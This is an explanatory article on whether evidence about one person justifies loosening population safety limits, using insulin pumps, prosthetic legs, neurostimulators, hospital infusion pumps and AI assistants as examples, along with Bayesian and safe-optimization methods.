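# When individual calibration may override population safety limits in adaptive devices and AI assistants

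## What population safety limits and individual calibration are

Some medical devices and AI products adapt to their user. An insulin pump is set to its wearer's insulin needs, a prosthetist tunes a powered artificial leg to one person's walk, and an AI assistant can follow one user's instructions and preferences. The makers of these systems also build in limits that apply to every user, because a setting that suits one person can injure another. Most users never notice the limits, but some have needs that fall outside them. Someone then has to decide whether the evidence about one person is good enough to set aside a limit meant for everybody.

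### A limit that causes harm

An adult with diabetes might need 150 units of insulin a day. Basal insulin, the slow background supply, would provide 4 units an hour. The rest would come as boluses, larger single doses for meals and for high glucose. Some people need even more. *Insulin Edema With Use of U-500 Regular Insulin* (Vasigh, Mohammady and Hopkins, 2020) describes a man who averaged about 250 units a day.

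Suppose this adult wears a t:slim X2 pump running an earlier version of Control-IQ, software that adjusts the insulin dose from glucose readings. According to the user guide from Tandem Diabetes Care, the manufacturer, the software accepts a daily insulin total of at most 100 units and limits the programmed basal rate to 3 units an hour. When it predicts high glucose, it can add a correction bolus of up to 6 units, at most once an hour.

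Suppose also that one unit lowers this person's glucose by 10 mg/dL. *Practical considerations for using concentrated U200 insulin in automated insulin delivery systems* (Marks, Chu and colleagues, 2025) uses this figure in a worked example. Lowering glucose from 250 to 110 mg/dL, the automatic correction's target, then takes 14 units. The pump gives 6 and waits an hour. If the glucose sensor loses contact for an eight-hour night, the software cannot raise the dose, and the person gets about 24 units of basal insulin instead of 32. Glucose stays high for hours, partly because of the limit.

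The person can still give a bolus by hand while awake, but this carries its own risk. *Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm* (Ware, Wilinska and colleagues, 2022) points out that insulin needs can rise sharply during illness, in puberty or before menstruation, and that built-in upper limits often stop the software from meeting them. Users then correct by hand and risk giving too much insulin, which can cause dangerously low glucose (hypoglycemia).

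For a child who uses 20 units a day, the same 6-unit ceiling allows nearly a third of a day's insulin in one dose. Nobody can take back a dose once it is delivered. According to *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas*, rapid-acting insulin under the skin peaks after roughly 90 minutes and may keep working for up to 8 hours, with large differences between patients. Software that responded to every high reading with more insulin would give new doses before earlier ones had taken full effect.

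### Limits, margins and settings

A *population limit* is a bound on what a system may do. Designers derive it from data or assumptions about all the system's intended users. The *safety margin* is the distance between that limit and the level at which they expect harm in a typical user. *Individual calibration* means adjusting the system's settings or parameters to fit one person's measurements, responses or preferences.

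A limit set for a typical person may not suit a particular one. Let L be the population limit on a dose, n the dose a given person needs, and h the dose that harms that person. When n is below L, the limit doesn't keep the person from getting the dose they need. For the adult above, n is greater than L, so if h is greater than n, raising the limit to a point between n and h would help without causing harm. For an unusually sensitive person, h may be below L, which makes the population limit too high. Nobody can measure h directly without risking that harm. Both n and h also change over time. A fever can raise them for a week, and a limit that suited the fever becomes dangerous when it ends.

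Some bounds come from the hardware, not from assumptions about users, so evidence about the wearer cannot change them. Pump cartridges hold 160 to 300 units of ordinary-strength insulin, as Marks and colleagues note, and every pump has a maximum delivery rate. When the software calculates a higher rate, the pump runs at its maximum and glucose takes longer to reach its target, as *A backstepping control of artificial pancreas for type 1 diabetes* (2026) notes of its own control method.

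A population limit can also be a formula. ADCES, the US association of diabetes care and education specialists, compared five insulin systems in July 2026. One of them, the Omnipod 5, can raise basal delivery to 400% of a rate that it calculates from the wearer's daily insulin. The multiplier is the same for everyone, but because the rate is individual, the ceiling in units per hour rises with the person's needs, unlike a flat limit of 3 units an hour.

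A *hard limit* is a bound that the person operating the system cannot exceed. An example is the 6-unit cap on automatic corrections, which the Tandem guide says "cannot be increased". A *soft limit* triggers a warning, but the operator can exceed it after confirming. Whether a bound is hard depends on who is operating the system and through which menu. MiniMed's *Setting a Max Basal Rate* describes a ceiling on the basal rates the wearer can program. But the ceiling is itself a setting whose value a health professional decides, and a warning appears whenever someone opens the screen to change it.

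Ceilings also differ in what they are meant to prevent. Tandem Diabetes Care's *Basal Limit Feature* gives the example of a user who leaves out a decimal point and programs 2.0 units an hour instead of 0.2. The Basal Limit blocks that entry but does not affect the doses that Control-IQ calculates. Marks and colleagues likewise describe the programmed maximums in the four systems they cover as guards against keystroke errors. On the twiist pump, however, ADCES lists the maximum basal rate as the ceiling on automated delivery. Raising a "maximum basal rate" therefore weakens a check on typing errors on one pump but lets the software give more insulin on another.

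The *default* is the setting that applies until someone changes it, and the *permitted range* is the span within which a user or clinician may change it. For example, Control-IQ's timed exercise mode lasts 30 minutes by default, and the user may choose any duration from 30 minutes to 8 hours.

### How the three systems work

Automated insulin delivery (AID) combines a glucose sensor, a pump and software that adjusts the dose every few minutes. Cambridge University Hospitals tells its patients that these systems deliver insulin as a constantly changing basal flow, boluses for carbohydrate, and corrections for high glucose. On most current systems, the user still has to enter the carbohydrate in each meal.

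In each cycle, Control-IQ uses a sensor reading to predict glucose 30 minutes ahead. The pump delivers the programmed basal rate if the prediction is within a middle band. It delivers less if the prediction is below the band, and may stop basal insulin altogether at 70 mg/dL or lower. It delivers more if the prediction is above the band, and can add a correction bolus at 180 mg/dL or higher. Other systems predict further ahead, 60 minutes in the Omnipod 5 and six hours in the twiist.

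As its last step, Control-IQ caps the delivery rate, whatever the prediction. It calculates the maximum from how strongly insulin lowers this person's glucose, how much insulin the person uses in a day, and how much is still active in the body. A separate check covers total insulin, including boluses. If the pump has delivered half of the entered daily total within two hours, and this persists for 20 minutes, it suspends delivery for at least 5 minutes. The adult who needs 150 units a day can enter only 100, so the check applies at 50 units, a third of the true daily need.

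A powered prosthetic leg has motors at the knee, the ankle or both, and its software has to decide how hard each joint should push at each moment of a step. The software first estimates the gait phase, meaning how far the wearer has got through the current stride. Reznick, Best and Gregg (2025), in *A Clinical Tuning Framework for Continuous Kinematic and Impedance Control*, work with a leg that treats the two halves of the stride differently. While the foot is on the ground, the torque τ at a joint follows the rule

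τ = −K(θ − θₑ) − Bω

where θ is the joint's angle and ω the speed at which it is turning. The joint behaves like a spring of stiffness K that pulls toward a resting angle θₑ, with a damper of strength B that resists fast movement. All three quantities change continuously with gait phase, walking speed and slope. While the foot is in the air, the motors instead drive the joint along a planned path of angles.

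The starting values come from people without amputations. The prosthetist tunes the leg by entering differences from those values, such as more ankle torque when the foot pushes off. Each difference has a permitted range. Reznick and colleagues chose the ranges by judgement, with the ends at a "safe but extreme value". Whenever the software recalculates the leg's behaviour, it also enforces bounds that the prosthetist does not set, including a minimum stiffness and a minimum and maximum damping.

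An AI assistant is a language model, a program that produces text using a very large set of learned numbers called weights, together with the software around it. It can be adapted to one user in three ways. The user can write instructions for how the assistant should behave, which the software sends to the model with each request. The software can also keep a stored memory of facts and preferences from earlier conversations and send the relevant ones to the model later. These two methods leave the weights unchanged. The third, fine-tuning, changes the weights by training the model further on new examples, sometimes using a small set of added weights called an adapter.

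The assistant's population limits are mostly rules about content and actions, such as refusing to give anyone instructions for a dangerous procedure because the developer cannot tell who is asking. A developer can enforce such a rule with a separate filter that blocks the model's output, much as the cap in an insulin pump limits the dose calculated by another component. But developers also train refusals into the model. The limit is then part of the same weights that produce every other answer, and an engineer cannot read or change it as a single number, as they can with the pump's cap.

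### Adjusting, widening and removing

"Overriding" a safety limit can mean three different things. The first is *adjusting*, which means choosing another value inside the permitted range, as when a Control-IQ user raises a programmed basal rate from 1.5 to 2 units an hour. The manufacturer has already judged every value in that range to be acceptable.

*Widening* extends the range of accepted values, as Tandem did when it replaced Control-IQ with Control-IQ+. Close Concerns' *Tandem announces US launch of Control-IQ+* reports that the accepted daily insulin range changed from 10 to 100 units to 5 to 200 units, and the accepted body weight range from 55 to 308 pounds to 20 to 440 pounds. The adult who needs 150 units a day can now enter the true figure. Tandem changed the population limit for all users of the new software, without requiring evidence about this particular person.

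*Removing* a limit often removes other protections too. The Tandem guide tells users who need more than 3 units an hour while the sensor is out of contact to turn Control-IQ off. This lifts the ceiling, but until the user turns the software back on, it won't cut the basal rate when glucose is falling. Removing a limit can still be sound practice if something else provides the protection. *Using technology to support diabetes care in hospital*, a UK guideline from the Joint British Diabetes Societies, recommends switching automation to manual mode for hospital patients who are unwell, because their needs can change quickly from day to day. The patient then adjusts the settings with support from the diabetes team.

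People also get around limits without changing any of them. Ordinary insulin, U100, has 100 units in each millilitre, and U200 has twice as many. The pump's software assumes the insulin is U100, so a ceiling of 3 units an hour allows 6 when the cartridge holds U200. Marks and colleagues advise clinicians who use U200 to halve the programmed doses, and to enter 100 units a day in Control-IQ for someone who needs 200. Their main purpose in using U200 is to make a cartridge last longer, but it also doubles every ceiling set in units. The US regulator has not approved U200 for these systems. In a cruder method, people report carbohydrate they have not eaten. ADCES warns users of the MiniMed 780G, who cannot override the dose it suggests, against entering such "fake carbs" because they raise the risk of hypoglycemia.

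The three acts are easy to tell apart when the limit is a number. A written instruction for an AI assistant to give shorter answers is clearly an adjustment. Fine-tuning on one user's examples is harder to classify, because someone who intends to adjust the assistant's style may also change what it refuses to do, and no displayed value would record the change.

### The two errors

A decision about one person's limit can go wrong either by loosening the limit for someone who cannot tolerate the looser setting or by keeping it unchanged for someone who could.

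For insulin delivery, *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* identifies hypoglycemia, largely from too much insulin or from exercise, as the greatest short-term risk, and high glucose, largely from too little insulin, as the longer-term risk. A severe low happens on a particular night and can be traced to a particular dose, whereas damage from high glucose builds up over a long time and is hard to trace to any one refusal to raise a limit. A designer who counts only acute events will therefore tend to set limits too tight for people with high insulin needs.

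Loosening a limit can also cause harm that nobody was watching for. The man whom Vasigh and colleagues describe was tired of refilling his pump. At his request, and after a discussion of the risks, his clinicians switched him to U-500, which is five times as concentrated as ordinary insulin. His average dose rose from about 250 units a day to 926. He gained weight, his legs swelled and he became short of breath. His doctors ruled out other causes and diagnosed fluid retention caused by insulin, which improved with treatment. This is a single case, and the man had not been troubled by a software ceiling. Vasigh and colleagues also leave open whether the concentration or the automation contributed. Still, neither his consent nor the recalculation of his settings for the new insulin prevented the harm.

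Refusing to override a limit also carries risk. The adult in the opening case who cannot get enough insulin from the software may accept high glucose, correct it by hand, turn the automation off or change the insulin in the cartridge. A limit can also be wrong for a whole group, such as pregnant women. *Use of Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System during Pregnancy* reports on a woman whose system's lowest glucose target was above the fasting level that doctors want in pregnancy.

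Anyone who proposes to raise the ceiling for that adult has to settle what record of doses and glucose would show that the person tolerates more, how long that record stays valid, and whether the wearer, a clinician, the manufacturer or a regulator has the authority to act on it. The answers may differ between limits, since a ceiling that allows for slow-acting insulin has a different purpose from one that catches a missing decimal point.

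A change that loosens a limit also needs to be reversible. The insulin software that Ware and colleagues studied has a "Boost" mode, which raises automated delivery by about 35% for a period the user chooses and switches off once glucose reaches its target. Going back from U200 to U100 insulin requires a full set of new doses and, on some pumps, a factory reset. A user of an AI assistant can quickly delete an instruction or a stored memory, but undoing a fine-tune requires a saved copy of the earlier weights.

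## How much evidence from one person justifies a looser limit

A population limit usually guards against several things at once, and measurements from one person bear on only some of them.

### What a safety margin covers

Designers leave a margin because tolerance differs between people and changes within one person with illness, exercise and sleep. The margin also covers sensor errors, users' typing mistakes, and pumps and motors that deliver slightly more or less than the software specifies. Some margins protect other people too, since a driver whose glucose falls too low can injure a pedestrian.

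Measurements from one person mainly reduce the uncertainty about how that person differs from everyone else. Suppose tolerance averages 100 across people, in arbitrary units of dose or force, with a standard deviation (SD) of 15. Each person's tolerance also varies from day to day with an SD of 8, and the device's errors have an SD of 5. If these sources of variation are independent and normally distributed, their variances (the squares of the SDs) add, so the total SD is √(225 + 64 + 25), or about 17.7. A limit that holds for 99% of people and days is then 2.33 SDs below the mean, at about 59.

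Now suppose clinicians learn that one user's long-run tolerance is exactly 100. The spread between people no longer matters for this user, but the SDs of 8 and 5 remain and combine to 9.4. The limit can rise to 78, so the margin shrinks from 41 to 22. More readings of the same average won't shrink it further. Clinicians might find from a long record that this user varies less from day to day than most people, but estimating a spread takes many more readings than estimating an average.

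A limit meant to catch typing errors works differently, because it depends on the wearer's dose rather than their tolerance. Tandem's Basal Limit must be above the rates the wearer uses, so someone who needs 4 units an hour needs a higher limit. Being able to tolerate 12 units an hour wouldn't make that person type more accurately, and a limit of 6 would still catch a slip from 4 to 40.

Rules that protect other people shouldn't change with the user's tolerance either. When a developer trains an AI assistant to withhold instructions for a dangerous procedure, the people at risk may never have met the user.

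Some limits exist mainly because people differ, and clinicians can set those from the person's own responses. In deep brain stimulation, implanted electrodes send electrical pulses into the brain, and the strength that helps one patient can cause side effects in another. *Low-Frequency Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* describes how researchers chose a range of strengths for each participant. They switched the stimulator off for at least 15 minutes and measured gait. They then tested strengths in random order, from half the participant's usual clinical setting up to the highest the participant could tolerate. The personal maximum was a strength above the clinical setting that did not make gait worse, or the clinical setting itself if they found none.

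That fallback is sensible because a failed search leaves the person where they started. But the maximum reflects gait during one kind of test, so it gives no information about harms the researchers did not measure or how the person would respond on a bad day months later.

### Updating a limit from one person's readings

From here on, the worked example uses only the differences between people, and it adds the other sources of variation back at the end. Tolerance has a mean of 100 and an SD of 15, so a limit that protects 99% of people is 100 − 2.33 × 15, or about 65.

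Measuring a person's tolerance directly would risk harming them, so a "reading" is an estimate from something milder, such as the strength at which they first report discomfort. If one reading has a standard deviation of 20 around the person's true tolerance, that is wider than the spread between people, so a single reading should move the limit only part of the way toward the value it suggests.

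Bayes' rule settles how far. It combines what designers knew about people in general (the prior) with the new data, and weights each by its precision. Write m and s for the population mean and SD, r for the SD of one reading, and x for the average of n readings. When both curves are normal,

weight on the readings: w = ns² / (ns² + r²)

estimate of the person's tolerance: m + w(x − m)

remaining variance: v = s²r² / (ns² + r²)

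limit at 1% risk: estimate − 2.33√v

For one reading of 120, the weight w is 225/625, or 0.36, so the estimate moves 36% of the way from 100 toward 120, reaching 107.2. The remaining SD is 12.

| Readings | Average | Weight on readings | Estimate | Remaining SD | Limit at 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 100 | 15 | 65.1 |
| 1 | 120 | 0.36 | 107.2 | 12.0 | 79.3 |
| 4 | 120 | 0.69 | 113.8 | 8.3 | 94.5 |
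| 16 | 120 | 0.90 | 118.0 | 4.7 | 107.0 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.69 | 79.2 | 8.3 | 59.9 |

The limit rises because the estimate goes up and the uncertainty around it goes down. The drop in uncertainty is enough to give even a typical person a looser limit. Four readings that average 100 leave the estimate at 100 but raise the limit from 65 to about 81. Anyone whose four readings average more than about 78, which is well below typical, gets a higher limit than the population's. The population limit is low because designers know nothing about the individual, and any decent information about that person makes some of the caution unnecessary.

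Calibration has to be able to tighten a limit as well as loosen it. In the last row, the person's four readings average 70, so the limit should fall to about 60. If this person stays on the population limit of 65, the risk is about 4.5% instead of the intended 1%. A clinic that reviews limits only when somebody asks for a looser one will never find these people, and a device that can only calibrate upward will leave them at the higher risk.

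The limit of 107 after sixteen readings applies to the person's average tolerance. A limit that holds on any given day must also allow for the day-to-day SD of 8 and the device SD of 5, which lowers it to about 93. This is still much higher than the population limit of 59 on the same basis, but further readings would not remove the margin needed for day-to-day and device variation.

Konigorski, Vedder and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization of Large Foundation Models for Health Interventions*, suggest the same kind of updating for treatment choices, starting from what works for most users and relying more on personal evidence as it accumulates. That evidence would come from N-of-1 trials, in which one person alternates between treatments over repeated periods and records the outcome. A patient with chronic pain, for example, might switch between two drugs each week and rate the pain daily.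 Alternating separates the effect of the treatment from that of a good week. Someone who raises a limit and feels well has no such comparison, so they can't tell whether the new limit is the reason.

Data from other people can also improve the starting estimate for an individual. In *Personalized Digital Health Modeling with Adaptive Support Users*, Yang, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) trained a prediction model for each person on that person's own records plus weighted data from other users, both similar and dissimilar. One task was to predict the rise in glucose after each meal, using ten days of records on 45 adults. Across their tasks, prediction error fell by about 25% where personal data were scarce and by up to 10% on the larger datasets. This is good evidence that a well-chosen prior helps when a person's record is short. But their error measure counts overestimates and underestimates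 equally, while a safety limit depends on the worst errors in one direction.

### Where the calculation breaks

The formula assumes that the person is a random draw from the population, but people who ask for looser limits aren't. Some ask because they tolerate more, while others need more or find the limit a nuisance. The man who moved to U-500 insulin asked because it was more convenient, which is no evidence about his tolerance. Suppose the people who ask have an average tolerance of 90 instead of 100. After one reading of 120, the correct limit for them is about 73 rather than 79. After sixteen readings the error is only 1 unit, so a wrong prior matters most when there are few readings.

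Selection among the readings is a worse problem, because more data won't fix it. A person with a true tolerance of 90 might take sixteen readings and show the clinician only the best four, which on average come out near 114. The formula then gives a limit of about 90, which leaves this person no margin. This can happen without dishonesty, for example when a user leaves out the nights when the sensor "seemed off" or applies only after an unusually good month.

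Repeated readings also do not cancel an error that is the same every time. If a sensor reads 10 units too high on one person's skin, all sixteen readings contain that error, and the limit comes out 9 units too high with very little apparent uncertainty.

Tolerance also drifts. Suppose that, for the person whose four readings gave a limit of 94.5, tolerance changes in independent monthly steps with an SD of 5. After six months without a new reading, the remaining SD has grown from 8.3 to 14.8, and the limit should be back at about 79, where it stood after a single reading. Old evidence loses weight without becoming worthless, so a personal limit should come with an expiry date or a schedule of new measurements.

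*Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues*, a review of implanted stimulators, describes a method in which patients test settings and compare each with the last, much like trying on glasses. The method respects what patients care about, but the review notes that their condition and needs change over time and that the results are hard to reproduce. Some insulin systems built by their users respond to such changes by automatically adjusting insulin sensitivity within fixed bounds.

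A short record provides very little evidence about rare severe harm. Suppose a limit carries a risk of one severe event in 1,000 nights, and a looser limit would triple it. Over 90 nights, the chance of seeing no event is 76% on the looser limit and 91% on the tighter one, so three months without an event are weak evidence that the looser limit is safe. As a rule of thumb, after n trials without an event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Thirty nights without an event are therefore compatible with a risk of one in ten per night. Showing that the risk is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 nights without an event, or more than eight years. The same arithmetic applies to the number of tests that an adapted AI model needs.

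People therefore rely on milder signs that occur more often, such as time spent with glucose slightly below 70 mg/dL. These signs help only if they reliably come before the severe harm, and in brain stimulation they may not. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge (2025), in *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*, point out that slightly too much current in the wrong place can start a seizure, and that sensitivity differs between patients.

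Dastin-van Rijn and Widge also show how noisy personal data can be. In one experiment they cite, brain stimulation shortened reaction times by 0.185 of an SD. The effect was far too consistent to be chance, but it was small compared with the variation between trials. With that much noise, a single setting needs about 117 trials before the standard error of its average falls to half the size of the effect. They also simulated patients with different amounts of noise and let software choose the settings over 1,200 trials each. When effects were smaller than 0.3 of an SD, the standard methods could not consistently find the best setting. They spent too many trials at the edges of the permitted range, where the model's estimates were most uncertain. This is a problem when those edges are safety limits. A modified method that avoided the edges worked with effects as small as 0.1 of an SD.

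A setting that looked best in one noisy record will often do less well in the next. *TEMPO-taVNS*, which describes a device for stimulating the outer ear, rightly calls the settings optimized for one participant in a single session an "unvalidated candidate" that needs testing in separate sessions. *Feasibility and Effectiveness of Personalized Home‐Based Neurostimulation for Teachers Experiencing Work‐Related Rumination* reports a test of settings that an algorithm chose for each of 38 people. Each person had one session of mild electrical brain stimulation with those settings and one sham session, and neither the participants nor the researchers running the sessions knew which was which. The team had planned for 71 participants but stopped early because the results were about twice as likely if personalized stimulation worked no better than the sham. This is weak evidence of no benefit,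 and it does not support the idea that the algorithm had found what suited each person.

The assumed distribution can also be wrong, and errors in its lower tail matter most. Suppose 97% of people have tolerances that follow the assumed curve, with a mean of 100 and an SD of 15, but 3% have an unrecognized condition that puts their tolerance around 50, with an SD of 10. The limit of 65 then exceeds the tolerance of nearly 4% of users instead of 1%. A designer with data on a few hundred people might see only a handful of these cases and mistake them for outliers.

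Models fitted to one group can fail in another that looks similar. Konigorski and colleagues cite work in which machine-learning models predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to treatment. The models did fairly well in the trial that supplied their data, but no better than chance in independent trials of the same treatments.

### What each error costs

The 1% in the example is a choice, and it follows from how bad each error is. Let p be the probability that a proposed limit exceeds the person's tolerance. Let H be the cost of loosening the limit for someone who cannot tolerate it, and R the cost of refusing someone who could. Loosening has an expected cost of pH, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p)R. Loosening is the better choice when

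p < R / (R + H)

If the harm is 99 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the threshold is 1%, and the person with four readings averaging 120 can have a limit of 94.5. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10% and the limit rises to about 103. If it is 999 times as bad, the threshold is 0.1% and the limit falls to about 88. The population limit is 65 at the 1% threshold, 81 at 10% and 54 at 0.1%. Two clinicians who agree on every measurement can therefore disagree about the limit, and more data may not settle their disagreement.

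R differs from person to person. It is zero for someone whose needs already fit under the population limit, so no amount of tolerance justifies a looser setting for them. It is large for the adult who needs 150 units of insulin a day.

A higher setting that switches itself off after a few hours, while the person is under observation, does less damage if it proves wrong than a permanent one. So the evidence from one person may be enough to justify a supervised trial before it is enough to justify a lasting change.

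A third option, besides loosening the limit or refusing to, is to measure again. In the example, going from one reading to four raises the justified limit by 15 units, and quadrupling the readings again to sixteen raises it by another 12.5. When a reading is quick and harmless, waiting for a few more is usually better than accepting a higher risk now. When readings are slow, as with outcomes that take months to appear, the person lives with the disadvantages of the stricter limit while waiting.

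### Testing upward in small steps

The most direct evidence about a setting above the population limit comes from trying it. *Bayesian optimization to select electrical stimulation parameters for neuromodulation* notes that regulators have approved only a limited range of settings for many uses of nerve and brain stimulators, and that fitting the settings to each patient might improve treatment significantly. But it is difficult to explore other settings without hurting the patient.

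Bayesian optimization finds good settings with few trials. Software uses a statistical model of how the outcome depends on the setting to choose an informative setting to try next, then updates the model with the result. The ordinary version may try unsafe settings. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, which tries only settings that its model predicts are likely to be safe. *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2021) extended SafeOpt to cases where safety and performance are measured separately.

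The model is a Gaussian process, which describes an unknown curve. For every setting, tried or not, it gives an estimate and an SD. The SD is small near tested settings and grows with distance from them. The user supplies a safety score, on which zero is the lowest acceptable value, and a starting set of settings known to be safe. After each trial, the software calculates a lower confidence bound for every setting, commonly the estimate minus 2 SDs. A setting joins the safe set when its lower bound is at or above zero. The software then picks the most uncertain setting in the safe set among those that might be best or might allow the set to grow.

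Here is one small expansion. Take the population limit of 65 as the starting point and consider raising it in steps of 5. Before any trial, the model expects scores around zero with an SD of 10, and a reading of the score has an SD of 1. The correlation between the scores at two settings a distance d apart is

c = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

where ℓ, the length scale, sets how quickly the curve can change. Let ℓ be 20. After one reading y at setting 65, the model for a setting at distance d is

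estimate = 100cy / 101

variance = 100 − 10,000c² / 101

Suppose the reading at 65 is 8, which is comfortably safe. At 70, c is 0.97, the estimate is 7.7 and the SD is 2.6, so the lower bound is 2.4 and the software adds 70 to the safe set. At 75, the estimate is 7.0, but the SD has grown to 4.8, so the lower bound is −2.6 and the software leaves 75 out. The software then tries 70 and gets a reading of 7. With two readings, the calculation uses matrices but follows the same logic.

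| Setting | Lower bound after the trial at 65 | Lower bound after the trial at 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| 70 | 2.4 | 5.2 |
| 75 | −2.6 | 1.9 |
| 80 | −7.2 | −2.4 |

The second trial adds 75 to the safe set but not 80. If the score at 70 had been 3 instead of 7, the lower bound at 75 would have been −4.2 and the expansion would have paused at 70. The person would keep 70, because its lower bound would still be positive.

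Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on recordings of 351 electrical stimulations, using 126 electrode arrangements, in rats with spinal cord injuries. The algorithm had to find arrangements that produced strong muscle activity without trying ones that produced too little. They also tested it on film recommendations, which are closer to software that adapts to a user. They fitted the prior to some users' ratings, then had the algorithm learn a new user's taste without suggesting films that user would rate below the overall average. In both tests SafeOpt's choices rarely fell below the threshold, while an ordinary algorithm's soon did, in one example with a fourth suggestion that the user disliked. Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned a small drone's flight controller in 30 trials without trying an unsafe setting.

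### What the guarantee assumes

SafeOpt comes with a proof that, with a probability the user chooses in advance, it tries only safe settings and, after enough trials, comes close to the best setting it can reach safely. If a stretch of unsafe settings separates two safe regions, the algorithm may never cross it and could miss a better setting on the other side.

The starting set must be safe for the individual user. If it is based on a population limit that protects 99% of users, the first trial is unsafe for one person in a hundred, because the limit is already too high for them. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review of the field, lists the initial safe set as a key assumption. According to the review, safety also depends heavily on parameters such as the length scale, and researchers have reported violations when these were wrong.

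The result in the example is sensitive to ℓ. With the same data but an ℓ of 10 instead of 20, the lower bound at 70 after the first trial is −2.6 instead of 2.4, and the limit does not move. The clinician has to choose ℓ before the first trial, so the value must come from other patients, physiology or simulation. Berkenkamp and colleagues advise against adjusting such parameters to the data during the search, because the confidence bounds may then miss the true curve. They recommend a cautious choice, which requires extra trials. A method for departing from the population limit therefore still relies on an assumption about the population, namely how abruptly anyone's response can change. A smooth model misses abrupt changes such as a seizure that starts without warning signs.

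The confidence multiplier is another weak point. With a multiplier of 2, the true score lies below the bound about 2.3% of the time. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that a constant multiplier roughly limits the chance of failure in each trial, but not over the whole series. In the worst case, with 30 trials whose bounds are all exactly zero and whose errors are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe trial is about 50%.

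A central criticism in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) is that every earlier implementation of SafeOpt-type methods, as far as the researchers know, replaced the multiplier from the proof with a convenient constant, usually 2, and so lost the guarantee. Their simulations show that the true curve can then leave the confidence band even in fairly easy cases. Using the correct multiplier doesn't fully solve the problem, because it requires an upper bound on the curve's "RKHS norm", a measure of how complicated the curve is. Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers currently have no reliable way to derive that bound from what they know about a system. When the researchers supplied a wrong bound, the algorithm tried unsafe settings.

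They propose basing safety on the steepest slope that the safety score can have, which is easier to judge. Suppose the score can fall by at most 1 for each unit increase in the setting, and a reading is off by at most 1. A reading of 8 at setting 65 then guarantees a score of at least 7 there, and at least zero up to setting 72. An engineer can often get a maximum slope from physics or a detailed simulation. This is much harder for a human body, but a clinician can at least understand what the slope means and disagree with a proposed value. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead gives an algorithm that estimates the missing norm from the data, with a proof that the result is safe.

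Other researchers relax the requirement itself. SafeOpt struggles when there are many settings to tune at once, and in a test with 1,000 of them by Wei, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems*, it did not expand beyond its starting points. Their own method can admit a setting when its *upper* confidence bound clears the threshold, but only if the user accepts a required probability of safety below one half. Otherwise it uses the lower bound. They used the method in simulations and to tune electrical stimulation that moves a person's muscles. This "probabilistic safety" is much weaker than most patients would expect from the term, so anyone who reviews such a method should ask what probability of safety it requires.

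The proofs also assume that the curve does not change during the search. Berkenkamp and colleagues partly address this by treating a known condition as an extra input to the model. They did this with the drone's flying speed, and a model for insulin dosing could do the same with illness. Trials in one condition then inform the model about similar ones. But each condition needs at least one setting already known to be safe. Without one, the algorithm should stop and request expert input.

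### Recent uses with people and simulated patients

The powered hip exoskeleton in *XoNav* (Sarkar, Sen and Arora, 2026) is an example of personal tuning. It guides people who cannot see where they are going, and signals them to slow down or stop by resisting the forward swing of the thigh like a spring. The resistance has to be just strong enough for the wearer to tell the two signals apart.

Ten healthy young men each completed 20 evaluations of the braking signals. In each evaluation, the wearer walked, felt 15 signals in random order and named them. A setting passed if at least 13 answers were right, and the software searched for the lowest stiffness that passed. Sarkar and colleagues capped the stiffness at 200 newton-metres per radian for everyone, and the software rejected any candidate above the cap before the wearer could feel it. The final "stop" settings ranged from 72 to 105,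 at most 53% of the cap.

The cap was the same for every wearer and no result could raise it, so this was personal tuning inside a population limit. The search needed no learned safe set and could begin with five random candidates, because the screen had already removed everything the researchers considered dangerous. This problem is much easier than SafeOpt's, and it is common, so a sensible step before arguing about a limit is to check whether a person's best setting comes near it. None of these ten wearers had a best setting near the cap. The sessions did not show whether any of them could have tolerated more than 200, or what would be safe for older or less steady walkers, for whom even 105 might be too much.

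Drug dosing is at an earlier stage. *Personalized Dose Guidance using Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2022) applied the approach to mealtime insulin doses, with the constraint that glucose should not fall below 70 mg/dL, and suggested adding the symptoms the patient feels. *Bayesian optimization on amortized search space* (2026) uses models of how a drug moves through the body and acts on it to find a personal dose in fewer steps. The researchers tested the method only on simulated patients generated from published population models. They warn that those models may not represent every group equally well, that the method's safety constraints are not comprehensive and give no clinical guarantee, and that a qualified clinician should review each recommended dose.

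## Hard limits and soft limits: evidence from hospital infusion pumps

Hospital nurses work with hard and soft limits every day on infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and fluids into a vein at a programmed rate. "Smart" pumps compare each dose with limits the hospital has chosen. About 90% of US hospitals reported using them in 2018 (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*). The pumps also log each alert and the nurse's response, so researchers can measure how nurses react to limits across millions of infusions.

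### From entry to infusion

The limits are stored in a *drug library*, a file that the hospital's pharmacists, doctors and nurses write and load onto its pumps. To start an infusion, the nurse selects the clinical area, the drug and its concentration, then enters the dose or rate and, for many drugs, the patient's weight. The software compares the entry with the limits for that drug in that area, and the infusion can start if the entry is within them.

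If the entry breaks a soft limit, the nurse can override the warning and start the infusion, reprogram the pump with another dose, or cancel and begin again. If it breaks a hard limit, the nurse can only reprogram or cancel.

In a newborn intensive care unit in Helsinki, the highest usual dose of the opioid fentanyl is 2 micrograms per kilogram an hour, and the soft limit, above which the pump shows a warning, is 2.2 (Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen and colleagues, 2022, *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*). A 3.5 kg baby on the highest usual dose gets 1.4 mL an hour from one of the standard solutions. The warning appears above 1.54 mL an hour, so a nurse who leaves out the decimal point and types 14 will see it.

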